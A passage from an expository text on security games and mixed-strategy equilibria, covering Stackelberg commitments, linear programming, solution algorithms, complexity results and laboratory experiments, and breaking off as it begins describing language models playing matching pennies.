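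If the attacker can watch, the defender should cover the first pair only half the time. The attacker then gets 3.5 from either target. If ties are broken in the defender's favor, the attacker chooses target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. The attacker also does better, with 3.5 instead of 3. But guarding targets 3 and 4 half the time helps the defender only because the attacker sees it, so the strategy is not part of any Nash equilibrium.

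Suppose the guard could also cover target 2 alone. The defender could then cover target 2 all the time and target 1 two-thirds of the time. The attacker would get 3 from either target, and an attack on target 1 would give the defender 9.67. This strategy belongs to a Nash equilibrium, because the defender loses nothing by covering target 1 less often when the attacker goes only to target 2. The defender still gets −2 in that equilibrium. Under the theorem, one strategy suits both situations, but the defender's payoff can differ between them.

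To see how often the problem arises, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. Each guard could cover only whole groups of two or three targets. With a single attack, the optimal commitment failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of the games, and the share fell to zero as they added more possible groups. Random payoffs seldom resemble a deliberate decoy, so a defender with real scheduling limits would still benefit from checking its own game.

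### Several attacks at once

The theorem fails much more often when the attacker can hit several targets at once, even if every guard covers just one target. Here is one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, with one guard and an attacker who can hit two of three targets.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered** | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| **Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered** | −10 / −11 | 0 / −3 | 0 / −3 |

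An attack on target 1 causes the defender a heavy loss, and placing the guard there reduces it by only 1. At target 2 or 3, the guard reduces the loss from an attack by 3. If the attacker can't watch, the defender can't deter an attack on target 1. In equilibrium, the attacker always attacks target 1 and one of the others, and the defender's average payoff is −12.5.

If the attacker is watching, the defender can make all three targets equally attractive by covering target 1 two-thirds of the time and targets 2 and 3 one-sixth of the time each. If the attacker then breaks the tie in the defender's favour, or the defender covers target 1 slightly more often, the attacker hits target 2 or 3, and the defender's average payoff is −5.

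This conflict doesn't arise with a single attack, because if the attacker goes to target 1, there is no second attack to draw the guard away. Against two attacks, the guard serves both to deter attacks and to limit damage, and the best coverage for deterrence differs from the best coverage for limiting damage.

In this example, underestimating the attacker's surveillance is much worse than overestimating it. A defender who uses the watched-attacker coverage against an attacker playing the simultaneous equilibrium gets −12.83 instead of −12.5. A defender who uses the simultaneous coverage against an attacker who is watching gets −12.5 when it could have had −5.

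The defender's optimal commitment is sometimes still a Nash strategy. With three identical targets, the defender should cover each with probability 1/3, whether the attacker hits one target or two and whether or not it can watch. In the random games, however, the optimal commitment was often not a Nash strategy when there were two or three attacks.

Finding a Stackelberg commitment against several simultaneous attacks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case, but Nash equilibria can still be found quickly. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026), which uses security games to test quantum computers, credits both results to Korzhyk, Conitzer and Ronald Parr.

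### More than one kind of attacker

Defenders rarely face a single attacker with known payoffs. A museum might usually expect a thief who wants the jewels, but occasionally a vandal who wants to damage a famous painting. In a *Bayesian* game, the defender knows how likely each type of attacker is but not which one it faces. Each type chooses its own best response, and the defender has to choose one set of odds for guarding the targets against all of them.

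With several types, finding the best commitment is NP-hard. Korzhyk and colleagues add that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation unless P equals NP. The simultaneous version may be easier. One algorithm finds its equilibria quickly in tests, but nobody has proved that it always does.

In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) asks a question he first posed in 2015: can any method find an equilibrium of simple security games with several attacker types in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size? In *More on AI and math*, a 2026 blog post, he wrote that to his knowledge the question was still open, and that a language model he had tried on it had handled some special cases but not the main problem.

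## Computing mixed strategies for large games

In the two-site game, setting two expected payoffs equal was enough to find the odds. In a larger game, the analyst doesn't know in advance which choices belong in the mixture, and setting all their expected payoffs equal can give the wrong answer, as it did with the three bombing targets. Checking every possible set of choices quickly becomes impractical, since a player with 50 choices has about a million billion such sets.

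### A game as a linear program

Linear programming avoids this search. It finds the numbers that maximize or minimize a weighted sum while keeping other weighted sums within fixed limits. In the two-site game, the defender guards sites 1 and 2 with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and t is a cap on the attacker's average gain. The attacker chooses between the sites with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and s is the average gain it can guarantee.

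| | Defender's program | Attacker's program |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Make t as small as possible | Make s as large as possible |
| **Conditions** | 2p₁ + 8p₂ ≤ t | 2q₁ + 7q₂ ≥ s |
| | 7p₁ + 4p₂ ≤ t | 8q₁ + 4q₂ ≥ s |
| | p₁ + p₂ = 1, neither negative | q₁ + q₂ = 1, neither negative |
| **Solution** | p₁ = 4/9, p₂ = 5/9, t = 16/3 | q₁ = 1/3, q₂ = 2/3, s = 16/3 |

The defender's program has one constraint for each attack, and the attacker's has one for each defence. The solution assigns probability zero to any choice that doesn't belong in the mixture.

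The two programs are *duals* of each other, meaning that the unknowns of one act as weights on the conditions of the other. Multiplying the defender's first condition by 1/3 and its second by 2/3, the attacker's equilibrium probabilities, and adding the results gives (16/3)p₁ + (16/3)p₂ ≤ t. Since p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, t is at least 16/3 for any defender schedule. Any other attacker mixture gives a lower bound on t in the same way, and the attacker's program finds the highest one. The duality theorem of linear programming, which for games is the minimax theorem, states that this highest lower bound equals the defender's lowest cap. An analyst can therefore easily check a computer's answer, because a schedule with a cap of 16/3 and an attack mixture with a guarantee of 16/3 must both be optimal.

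### From linear programs back to games

George Dantzig showed in 1951 that a linear program can also be converted into a zero-sum game. Suppose a shopper needs 4 units of protein and can buy tins that contain 2 units and cost 3 each. If x is the number of tins, the program is to minimize 3x while 2x is at least 4. The dual program is to choose a price y for a unit of protein that maximizes 4y, while the protein in a tin is worth no more than the tin, so 2y is at most 3. Dantzig's construction turns the two programs into a zero-sum game in which both players have the same three choices. The table gives the row player's payoff.

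| | Y | X | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Y** | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| **X** | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| **T** | 4 | −3 | 0 |

This game is rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, and the optimal strategy plays Y with probability 3/9, X with probability 4/9 and T with probability 2/9. Dividing the probability of X by that of T gives the number of tins to buy, 2, and dividing the probability of Y by that of T gives the price of protein, 1.5. Both linear programs then have an optimal value of 6.

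The division fails if T has probability zero, as Dantzig noticed. *On the Equivalence of Semidefinite Programming and Zero-Sum Semidefinite Games* (Elliott, Ickstadt and colleagues, 2026) gives a small program that has a solution, although the matching game has an optimal strategy that never uses T. Ilan Adler fixed this in 2013 by first rewriting the program as a system of inequalities. In 2023 Bernhard von Stengel fixed it by giving one player an extra choice, which wins 1 against everything except T and loses a large amount against T. If the program has a solution, the new game is still worth 0 to both players. An opponent who never used T would lose 1 to the extra choice, so every optimal strategy for that opponent must use T. If the program has no solution, the optimal strategies provide a proof of this.

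### The algorithm of November 2026

The usual way to solve a linear program is the *simplex method*. The schedules and caps that satisfy the conditions form a region with flat sides, and the method moves along the edges from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner has a lower cap. In the two-site game, it could start at "always guard site 1", with a cap of 7, and move along one edge to the corner where the cap is 16/3.

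Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method gave the first proof that linear programming can be solved in polynomial time. But as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the number of arithmetic operations in that guarantee may grow with the number of digits in the data. Whether an algorithm could avoid this was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm that its model had found, one of several results that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The limit on its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of unknowns and conditions, which for a matrix game are the numbers of choices on each side. Replacing the 7 in the two-site game with a number that has a million decimal places would make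 each step slower, but it wouldn't raise the limit on the number of steps.

Few analysts will notice the difference, because payoffs in security problems are estimates with two or three meaningful digits, so the old dependence on the number of digits did little harm. The new guarantee also doesn't help with games whose matrices are too large to write down.

On the same day, OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path of edges always joins any two corners of a linear program's feasible region. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore can't be fast on every problem. But this worst-case result is far from ordinary computing. Huiberts notes that the smallest region in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Real simplex programs also shift the constraint limits slightly as they run, and she and her colleagues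 had already proved that a version with such shifts takes polynomial time.

### Too many choices to list

The Colonel Blotto game quickly becomes unmanageable as the numbers of troops and battlefields grow, but it is still small with two battlefields. *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) defines a version in which the attacker wins a battlefield only by sending more troops there than the defender. If each side has two troops, each can send none, one or both to the left battlefield and the rest to the right. The attacker wins nothing if the two divisions match and exactly one battlefield if they don't. In equilibrium, both sides choose each division with probability 1/3.

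| Troops | Battlefields | Ways to divide them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,001 |
| 20 | 10 | 10,015,005 |
| 100 | 10 | about 4.3 trillion |

A Blotto game with 20 troops on each side and ten battlefields has a payoff matrix of about 100 trillion entries. The full matrix is unnecessary if a commander's payoff is the sum of the results at the separate battlefields, because the average payoff then depends only on the probability of each number of troops at each battlefield. The calculation needs 210 of these probabilities for each side, plus some conditions ensuring that they come from real divisions of 20 troops. Coverage probabilities in security games reduce the computation in the same way. The shortcut fails if, for example, the prize goes to whoever wins most of the battlefields. Many variants of Blotto remain unsolved, according to Mott and colleagues.

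One variant has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. The attacking troops know the probabilities both generals use, but not the actual draws, and they all desert if their average chance of capture exceeds a threshold. With two troops on each side and a threshold of 0.6, the defender can guarantee itself an average payoff of at most 1/3, counting 1 for losing no battlefield and 0 for losing one, while the attacker can't hold the defender below 0.4. The minimax theorem doesn't apply, even though each side has finitely many choices, because a tiny change in the probabilities can make the whole army desert, so the expected payoff isn't always an average of entries in a payoff table.

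### Starting small and adding best responses

The *double oracle* method starts with a few choices for each side and solves that small game. It then searches the full game for each side's best response to the solution, adds these responses to the small game and repeats. (An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best response.) The two-site game with the remote shed illustrates the method, starting from "guard site 1, attack site 1".

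| Round | Defences in the small game | Attacks in the small game | Attacker's guarantee | Defender's cap | Choice to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Site 1 | Site 1 | 2 | 7 | Attack site 2 |
| 2 | Site 1 | Sites 1 and 2 | 4 | 7 | Guard site 2 |
| 3 | Sites 1 and 2 | Sites 1 and 2 | 5.33 | 5.33 | None |

The cap is what the attacker's best response in the full game would earn against the defender's current odds, and the guarantee is what the defender's best response would lose against the attacker's current odds. When the two are equal, the solution of the small game also solves the full one. In this example, the shed never entered the calculation. An analyst can also stop early, since the error is at most the difference between the cap and the guarantee.

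The method always finishes, because the game has finitely many choices and every round before the last adds at least one new one. In the worst case it adds them all, but it often needs only a small fraction. It requires a quick way to find best responses. In Blotto games where the payoff is the sum of the battlefield results, a computer can find the best response to a known mixed strategy by working through the battlefields one at a time, keeping only the best total for each number of troops used so far.

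Lin and colleagues prove that, in their sensor networks, finding an exact best response is NP-hard for both sides once the defence is mixed. If the attacker knows where the sensors are, its chance of slipping past them is a product of one factor for each link in the route. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the best route is a shortest path, which is easy to compute. This method fails when the defender randomises. Suppose one perfect sensor is equally likely to be on either of two links. Each link is unwatched half the time, so multiplying would give an attacker who uses both links a 1/4 chance of getting through. The true chance is zero, because the sensor is always on one of them.

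They therefore use a quick search to find good sensor layouts and routes, then use these to refine a small game. On networks small enough to list every choice, the defender's payoff differed from the full solution by an average of 0.466% in simultaneous play and 0.433% when the attacker could observe the defender's probabilities. Their search for a single fixed layout, a separate problem, came within 3.64% of the best one on average. These are good results, but they come from networks that can be solved without the quick search. On larger networks there was no full solution to compare with, and a search that finds no better response doesn't prove that none exists.

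### Learning by repeated play

Two simulated players can also approach an equilibrium by playing each other many times. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these frequencies approach an equilibrium in zero-sum games.

| Rounds played | Share with the guard at site 2 | Share of attacks on site 1 | Cap minus guarantee |
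|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.290 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.539 | 0.318 | 0.11 |
| Equilibrium | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0 |

The averages approach the equilibrium, but actual play keeps cycling through the same four cells as the best-response loop, staying longer in each one as time goes on. In every round from 891 to 955, the guard is at site 1 and the attack is at site 2. A defender who used fictitious play against a real attacker would be completely predictable to anyone who knew the rule. The defender can instead run the simulation first and use the final averages as its odds.

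The *multiplicative weights* method changes the probabilities gradually. Each choice has a weight, and its probability is proportional to that weight. After every round, a player multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well the choice would have done. Suppose both sides start at 50:50 and each extra point of payoff multiplies a weight by 1.1. Attacking site 2 has a payoff 0.5 higher than attacking site 1, so its probability rises to 0.512. Guarding site 1 loses 1.5 less than guarding site 2, so its probability rises to 0.536.

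The averages converge here because multiplicative weights, with suitably small adjustments, drives each player's *regret* towards zero. Regret is the extra amount per round that a player would have earned by making the best single choice every time. Suppose the attacker has gained an average of g per round. Against the defender's average odds, no attack can earn more than g plus the attacker's regret. Against the attacker's average odds, no defence can lose less than g minus the defender's regret. These two bounds differ by the sum of the two regrets, so the gap between them also falls towards zero.

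This sum is also called the *duality gap*. In *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2025) survey the results on learning and propose reducing the gap directly. They point out that a single linear program is enough in principle, but it may have thousands of unknowns and conditions, and a learning player may never see the whole matrix. Researchers proved in 2018 that the current odds in several standard methods, including multiplicative weights, don't converge even though the averages do. In zero-sum games, the current odds do converge in "optimistic" versions, which use the latest change in payoffs to forecast the next one. The method of Fasoulakis and colleagues solves a linear program at every step, usually one much smaller than the program for the whole game. In their tests, it was about as fast as an optimistic method,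 and often faster, even with thousands of choices for each player.

### When the payoffs are not opposed

The regret argument works because one side's average gain is the other's average loss. This need not hold in a general two-player game, and no single linear program gives the equilibrium either. Nobody has found a method that is fast on every such game, and there is good reason to think none exists.

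Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, so the only difficulty is finding it. Computer scientists compare this problem with a puzzle called End of the Line. The solver knows one end of one path in a huge network of separate one-way paths and loops, and must find another end. Another end must exist, but following the path could take exponentially many steps. The problems that reduce to this puzzle form a class called PPAD, and a problem in the class is *PPAD-complete* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

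Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and so is finding a close approximation. As *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for exponentially small errors, and Chen, Deng and Teng extended it to errors that shrink only as a power of the game's size. A faster method exists for a fixed error, such as 1% of the largest payoff. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that some approximate equilibrium always uses only about log n of the n choices, counting repeats, so a computer can search all mixtures of that size in roughly n^(log n) steps. With a thousand choices, the search could still take about 10³⁰ steps. Aviad Rubinstein proved in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) that, for some fixed error, no method can be much faster, provided that the End of the Line problem takes exponential time.

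That last assumption has become less secure. It is modelled on the *exponential time hypothesis*, which held that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis and published the proof with a computer-checkable version, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) discusses the version for End of the Line, which is a separate statement. However, because solutions to End of the Line can be checked quickly, a computer can translate the puzzle into a logic problem of similar size, and a fast enough method for logic problems would solve it. The assumption about End of the Line is compatible with a method that takes about 2^(n/log n) steps, but not with one that takes 2^(n^0.9). Rubinstein's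 bound therefore depends on how far below exponential time the new methods can go.

The PPAD-completeness results don't rely on either hypothesis, so they still hold. The refutation also doesn't make equilibria easier to find in practice. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use for logic problems.

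Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a manuscript titled "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* conjectured a theorem of this kind. It would mean that End of the Line stays hard when translated into a form where a small share of the conditions may fail. In games with many players, it could then be hard even to find mixed strategies that leave almost every player nearly satisfied. For one attacker and one defender, Rubinstein's result already covers approximate equilibria.

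These problems don't arise in most of the security games in the previous section, because the defender can treat those games as zero-sum and solve a linear program.

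## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

In the two-site game, the attacker's equilibrium probabilities depend only on the defender's payoffs. If attacks on site 1 become more profitable by the same amount whether or not the guard is there, the attacker should still choose site 1 one time in three. Holt and Palfrey tested this prediction on 96 students at the University of Virginia.

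### The two-site game played for money

Each student kept the same role and opponent for a whole session. Each pair played 20 rounds with one set of payoffs and 20 with another, and half of the sessions used the reverse order. The screen labelled the choices only as top or bottom and left or right, without mentioning guards or attacks.

Site 2 always gave the attacker 4 if guarded and 7 if not. Site 1 switched between a lower and a higher pair of gains, and the higher pair was always 6 if guarded and 12 if not. For 48 students, the lower pair was the original 2 and 8, so the higher pair added 4 to each gain. For the other 48, the lower pair was 3 and 6, so the higher pair doubled each gain.

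| Attacker's gain at site 1 (guarded, unguarded) | Attacks on site 1: equilibrium | Attacks on site 1: observed | Guard at site 2: equilibrium | Guard at site 2: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 6, 12 (same students) | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 3, 6 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6, 12 (same students) | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

When both gains rose by 4, the attack rate at site 1 should have stayed at 0.33, but it rose to 0.59. It went up in 18 of the 24 pairs, fell slightly in three and stayed the same in three. If the change in payoffs had made no difference, a gap this large would have appeared by chance about four times in 10,000. When both gains doubled, the attack rate should have fallen from 0.50 to 0.33, but it rose from 0.49 to 0.63.

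The defenders moved in the predicted direction, guarding site 1 much more often once it became more attractive. But after the rise of 4 they still guarded site 2 in 19% of rounds instead of the predicted 11%, so an attack on site 1 gained about 7.1 on average and an attack on site 2 about 6.4. The attackers therefore had good reason to prefer site 1. The defenders were making a mistake, because guarding site 2 lost them about 2.3 more than guarding site 1, or 23 cents each time.

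Even so, the whole departure from equilibrium had little effect on payoffs. If the two sides' choices were independent, the average attacker gained about 6.85 a round, compared with an equilibrium value of 6.67, a difference worth less than two cents.

The equilibrium prediction was almost exactly right for both sides in the game with gains of 3 and 6, and right about the attackers in the original two-site game. It failed badly in the game where, in equilibrium, the defender guards one site eight times in nine.

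### Quantal response equilibrium

Holt and Palfrey explain these results with *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. In this model, players sometimes make mistakes, but they choose better options more often than worse ones, and the more a mistake would lower their payoff, the less often they make it. As in a Nash equilibrium, each side responds to the probabilities the other side actually uses.

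In the usual version, called *logit*, the chance of choosing site 1 over site 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ)),

where Δ is the expected payoff from site 1 minus the expected payoff from site 2. The number λ measures how sharply players respond to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 they toss a fair coin, and as λ grows their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. The value that best fits the students' choices is 0.7, with payoffs in ten-cent units. A site that pays one unit more then attracts 67% of choices, and a site that pays three units more attracts 89%.

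Quantal response explains why the attack rate rises. In the Nash equilibrium of the game with gains of 6 and 12, the defender guards site 1 eight times in nine, even though guarding either site gives the same expected loss. Quantal response players would split evenly between two equally good options. They guard site 1 most of the time only if guarding site 2 is clearly worse, which requires the attacker to choose site 1 more often than the equilibrium rate of one in three.

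With λ = 0.7, the model gives an attack rate at site 1 of 0.36 in the original game, compared with an observed 0.33, and 0.59 in the game with gains of 6 and 12, compared with about 0.6. For the game with gains of 3 and 6 it gives 0.41, which is further from the observed 0.49 than the Nash prediction is.

The model can be tested even though λ is adjustable. Holt and Palfrey proved that adding the same amount to both gains at site 1 raises the attack rate there for every positive λ, and for any smooth response rule that treats the two options alike and favours the better one. A flat or falling rate would therefore have counted against the whole approach. The prediction for doubling holds only when λ is below some threshold. If players are precise enough, the attack rate falls, as Nash predicts.

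In a second test, the experimenters estimated the two payoffs at site 2 from the students' choices, treating the true values, 7 and 4, as unknown. The quantal response model gave 7.1 and 3.7, close enough that the difference could be chance. The Nash model gave 7.6 and 3.1, and the statistical test firmly rejected it. The quantal response estimates relied on a λ fitted using the true payoffs, but estimating λ at the same time gave almost the same answer (7.2 and 3.7). Researchers who infer what terrorists want from where they strike could therefore get the values wrong if they assume Nash play.

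Quantal response equilibrium has the same mathematics as Harsanyi's account of mixed strategies, except that it keeps the private payoff differences that he let shrink to zero. These differences can represent inattention, miscalculation or motives the experimenter doesn't see, but the model doesn't specify which.

Holt and Palfrey describe a 2013 experiment based on the problem of placing three patrols at eight airport gates. The researchers computed a defence against attackers who make quantal response errors, then had 40 paid volunteers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, play the attackers. In most cases this defence stopped more attacks than defences based on other assumptions about the attackers' behaviour.

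### When attacking costs more

The prediction for the costly-defence game is equally odd, because the attack rate stays at 3/8 when the cost of attacking changes. Holt, Sahu and Smith (2022) tested a game of this kind in *An experimental analysis of risk effects in attacker‐defender games*. The defender chooses a high or low alert, and the attacker chooses to attack or wait. A successful attack costs the defender a lot, and a failed one costs the attacker a lot.

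In the laboratory, attackers attacked less often when attacking cost more, although the Nash equilibrium predicts no change. Risk aversion alone can't explain this, because the prediction is the same for risk-averse players. The best-fitting model combined risk aversion with noisy responses.

### A contest over the defender's money

Carsten De Dreu and Jörg Gross, who study the psychology of conflict, have used a contest described in *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe*. An attacker and a defender each start with 10 units and secretly decide how many to invest. Both lose what they invest. If the attacker invests more than the defender, the attacker keeps its own remaining units and takes the defender's. Otherwise each side keeps what it did not invest.

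No pair of fixed investments is stable. If the defender invests nothing, the attacker does best to invest 1. The defender would then do better to invest 1 too, the attacker to invest 2, and so on until the defender invests 5. The attacker would now have to invest 6 to take the defender's remaining 5 units, so the attacker does best to invest nothing, and the defender can go back to 0.

The indifference condition gives the equilibrium probabilities. The attacker invests nothing 40% of the time and invests 2.62 on average, while the defender invests nothing 10% of the time and invests 3.38 on average. Neither side invests more than 6.

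According to *Political games of attack and defence*, attackers invest less often and less heavily than defenders, as the theory predicts, but both sides invest substantially more than the equilibrium amounts. Investments above 6 are common, and both sides earn less than predicted. One proposed explanation for these departures from the theory is that people care about more than their own money. They may value winning, or dislike harming someone else. But this explanation needs independent evidence of what players value, because otherwise it could account for any result.

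### One weak link is enough

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, studied a defender who must hold all four targets and an attacker who needs to take only one, as with a pipeline, where a single break stops the flow. The 96 subjects, all students at Purdue University, met a new opponent every round and switched roles halfway through each set of 20 rounds. Holding all four targets was worth 200 tokens to the defender, and taking a target was worth 40 or 80 to the attacker. Both sides lost every token they spent.

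Under one rule, which the researchers call the auction, whoever puts more tokens on a target wins it. Under the other, the lottery, a player's chance of winning a target is that player's share of the tokens placed there. The theory gives very different advice for the two:

- In the auction, the attacker should pick at most one target at random and attack it with a random amount. The defender should put a random amount on every target, or sometimes give up and spend nothing.
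- In the lottery, the attacker should spread a small, equal amount over all four targets. Luck in each fight makes the payoffs change smoothly, and with the smaller prize there is even a pure equilibrium, with 3.2 tokens from the attacker and 16.1 from the defender on each target.

| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker hits at most one target: theory | Observed | Defender covers all four: theory | Observed |
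|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, 40 | 100% | 89% | 100% | 87% |
| Auction, 80 | 100% | 81% | 62.5% | 62% |
| Lottery, 40 | 0% | 54% | 100% | 92% |
| Lottery, 80 | 0% | 51% | 83% | 84% |

The defenders' coverage is close to the theory in all four rows, though under the lottery rule the amounts they spent varied widely when they should have been equal. The attackers mostly followed the theory under the auction rule but mostly departed from it under the lottery rule, attacking all four targets only 24% of the time with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that both results come from a habit of concentrating on one target, which seems natural because one success is enough. If so, the good match under the auction rule is weak evidence that the students had worked out the equilibrium, because the habit leads to the same behavior.

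Attacking a single target did not clearly lower earnings. Among lottery attackers with the smaller prize, single-target attacks and attacks on all four targets earned about the same on average (2.84 and 3.13 tokens). Excluding attackers who spent more than twice the equilibrium amount, the averages were 3.83 and 6.66.

Both sides overspent, by 21% to 47% under the lottery rule and by about 10% to 22% under the auction rule. Sheremeta (2019, *The attack and defense games*) writes that opposed aims in attack-and-defence games generally lead to a mixed equilibrium, but that behavioural considerations could change it substantially.

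### Defenders against three kinds of attacker

In the experiments above, each side's behaviour depended on another person's. Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, avoided this by having 927 American volunteers from Mechanical Turk play the defender against a computer. In each of 100 rounds, the defender chose whether to monitor a network and the attacker chose whether to hack it. The table shows the defender's average payoff in points.

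| | Hack | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor** | 3 | −2 |
| **Don't monitor** | −10 | 0 |

In equilibrium, the defender monitors two times in three and the attacker hacks two times in 15. The defender loses 4/3 of a point a round, so a starting balance of 200 falls to about 67. One group of volunteers faced an attacker with these equilibrium odds, another faced one that hacked at random with probability one half, and the third faced an adaptive attacker that used fictitious play against the defender's past choices.

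| Attacker | Most a defender could expect to finish with | Average finish |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium odds | 67 | 67 |
| Hacks half the time | 250 | 156 |
| Adaptive | 395.5 | 132 |

Everyone averages about 67 against the equilibrium attacker, however they play, as the minimax theorem guarantees. The best plan against the attacker that hacked half the time was to monitor in every round, and volunteers monitored in 82% of rounds. They achieved about half of the possible improvement over 67.

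The adaptive attacker was the most exploitable of the three, because anyone who knew its rule could predict it exactly. Volunteers captured only about a fifth of the available improvement. Those who saw fixed payoffs finished with 163 on average, while those who had to learn the hidden odds of stopping a hack by experience finished with 107. Moisan and Gonzalez conclude that defence software should adapt to attackers, because people are poor at exploiting an opponent that adapts. That may be right, but the experiment tested people defending against a program, and the advice is for programs defending against people.

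### Do individuals randomise?

In the first round of that experiment, 65% of the volunteers who saw fixed payoffs chose to monitor, close to the equilibrium share of 66.7%. Each volunteer had made only one choice, so the match can't show that any of them was randomizing. The match may also be partly luck, since the share was 75% and 72% in the two versions that described the same game with uncertain outcomes.

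Averages can hide how individuals play in longer experiments too, because a group can look perfectly mixed even if each member always makes the same choice. Barry O'Neill argued in 1987 that the minimax theory described his subjects' play well, but in 1990 James Brown and Robert Rosenthal re-examined his experiment and rejected the theory's predictions. Group frequencies in such games often come close to equilibrium while individual players depart from it.

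Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) studied individual players in *Man versus Nash*. Sixty undergraduates played 200 rounds of one of two games. They played each other for the first 23 rounds. Then, without telling them, the experimenters replaced each opponent with a computer that chose at random using the equilibrium probabilities. Every mixture earns the same on average against such an opponent, so players have no incentive to move towards the equilibrium mixture or away from it. The experiment tests whether they stay at that mixture anyway.

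In one of the games, which was zero-sum, the row player gains 1 if both players choose left, 2 if both choose right and nothing if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses left two-thirds of the time. For 20 of the 30 students who played this game, the frequency of choosing left in the last 100 rounds was statistically incompatible with two-thirds. Across both games, the figure was 41 of 60.

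A mixed strategy also requires each draw to be independent of earlier ones. A simple check is to count *runs*, which are unbroken stretches of the same choice. (Left, left, right, left has three.) A player who switches too often has too many runs, and one who repeats choices too often has too few. Of the 60 students, 26 failed the check, and 22 of those had too few runs.

That is the opposite of what researchers usually find when they ask people to make up a random sequence. People then tend to alternate too much and produce too few long runs, as Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026) note in their review of older research in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*. The difference may come from the task, since someone playing a game may stick with a choice that seems to be working. An opponent can exploit either habit.

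Shachat and colleagues then fitted a *hidden Markov model*, which assumes that each student follows one of several strategies and occasionally switches, and that only the choices are observed. They allowed four strategies: always left, always right, 50:50 and the equilibrium odds. Students in both roles favoured 50:50, whether or not those were the equilibrium odds. In the fitted model, row players use 50:50 about 41% of the time in the long run, the equilibrium odds 32%, and a single fixed choice 27%. For column players the shares are 54%, 10% and 36%. Students who abandoned one fixed choice often switched straight to the other, which produces a slow cycle.

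Playing against another person may make people slightly less predictable. Kim and colleagues had nine people play 108 matches of rock-paper-scissors against each other, with 300 rounds per match. They counted the new patterns that appear as a player's moves are read in order, a number that is lower for repetitive sequences. Nobody playing against a random number generator had scored above 84. Most sequences from matches between people also scored below 84, but a few scored above it. When a player countered the opponent's favourite recent move, the opponent tended to spread later moves more evenly across the three options. With nine participants, the evidence is only suggestive, but the effect is plausible because an opponent who punishes a habit gives the player a reason to drop it.

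### Safe play in unprofitable games

The other game in *Man versus Nash* was one of the unprofitable games that Aumann and Maschler found puzzling. Each player can take a safe payoff of 1, or gamble and get either 2 or 0 depending on the other player's choice.

| | Gamble | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamble** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Safe** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the Nash equilibrium both sides gamble half the time and average a payoff of 1, the same as the safe choice guarantees. Of the 30 students who played this game, 16 gambled significantly less than half the time, though most of those 16 still gambled now and then. In the hidden Markov model, players in one role increasingly settled on a 50:50 mix, while players in the other divided their time mostly between that mix and the safe choice.

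50:50 was also popular where it was not the equilibrium, so its success here is weak support for Nash. Shachat and colleagues cite an earlier study by John Morgan and Martin Sefton of larger unprofitable games, in which each player had three choices. Neither the Nash strategy nor the safe strategy described play accurately in that study. The experiments suggest that few people apply either rule consistently, and they do not settle whether a sensible player should prefer the safe strategy for its guarantee.

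### Language models and a lopsided prize

One might expect language models to be good at mixing, because they write by drawing one word or part of a word at a time from a probability distribution. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested three models whose weights anyone can download (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

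They played a version of *matching pennies* that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had used with people in 2001. The row player wants the choices to match and the column player wants them to differ, much like a guard and an intruder. One of the row player's prizes is larger than the rest. With a base prize of $10 and the largest multiplier, 8, the payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
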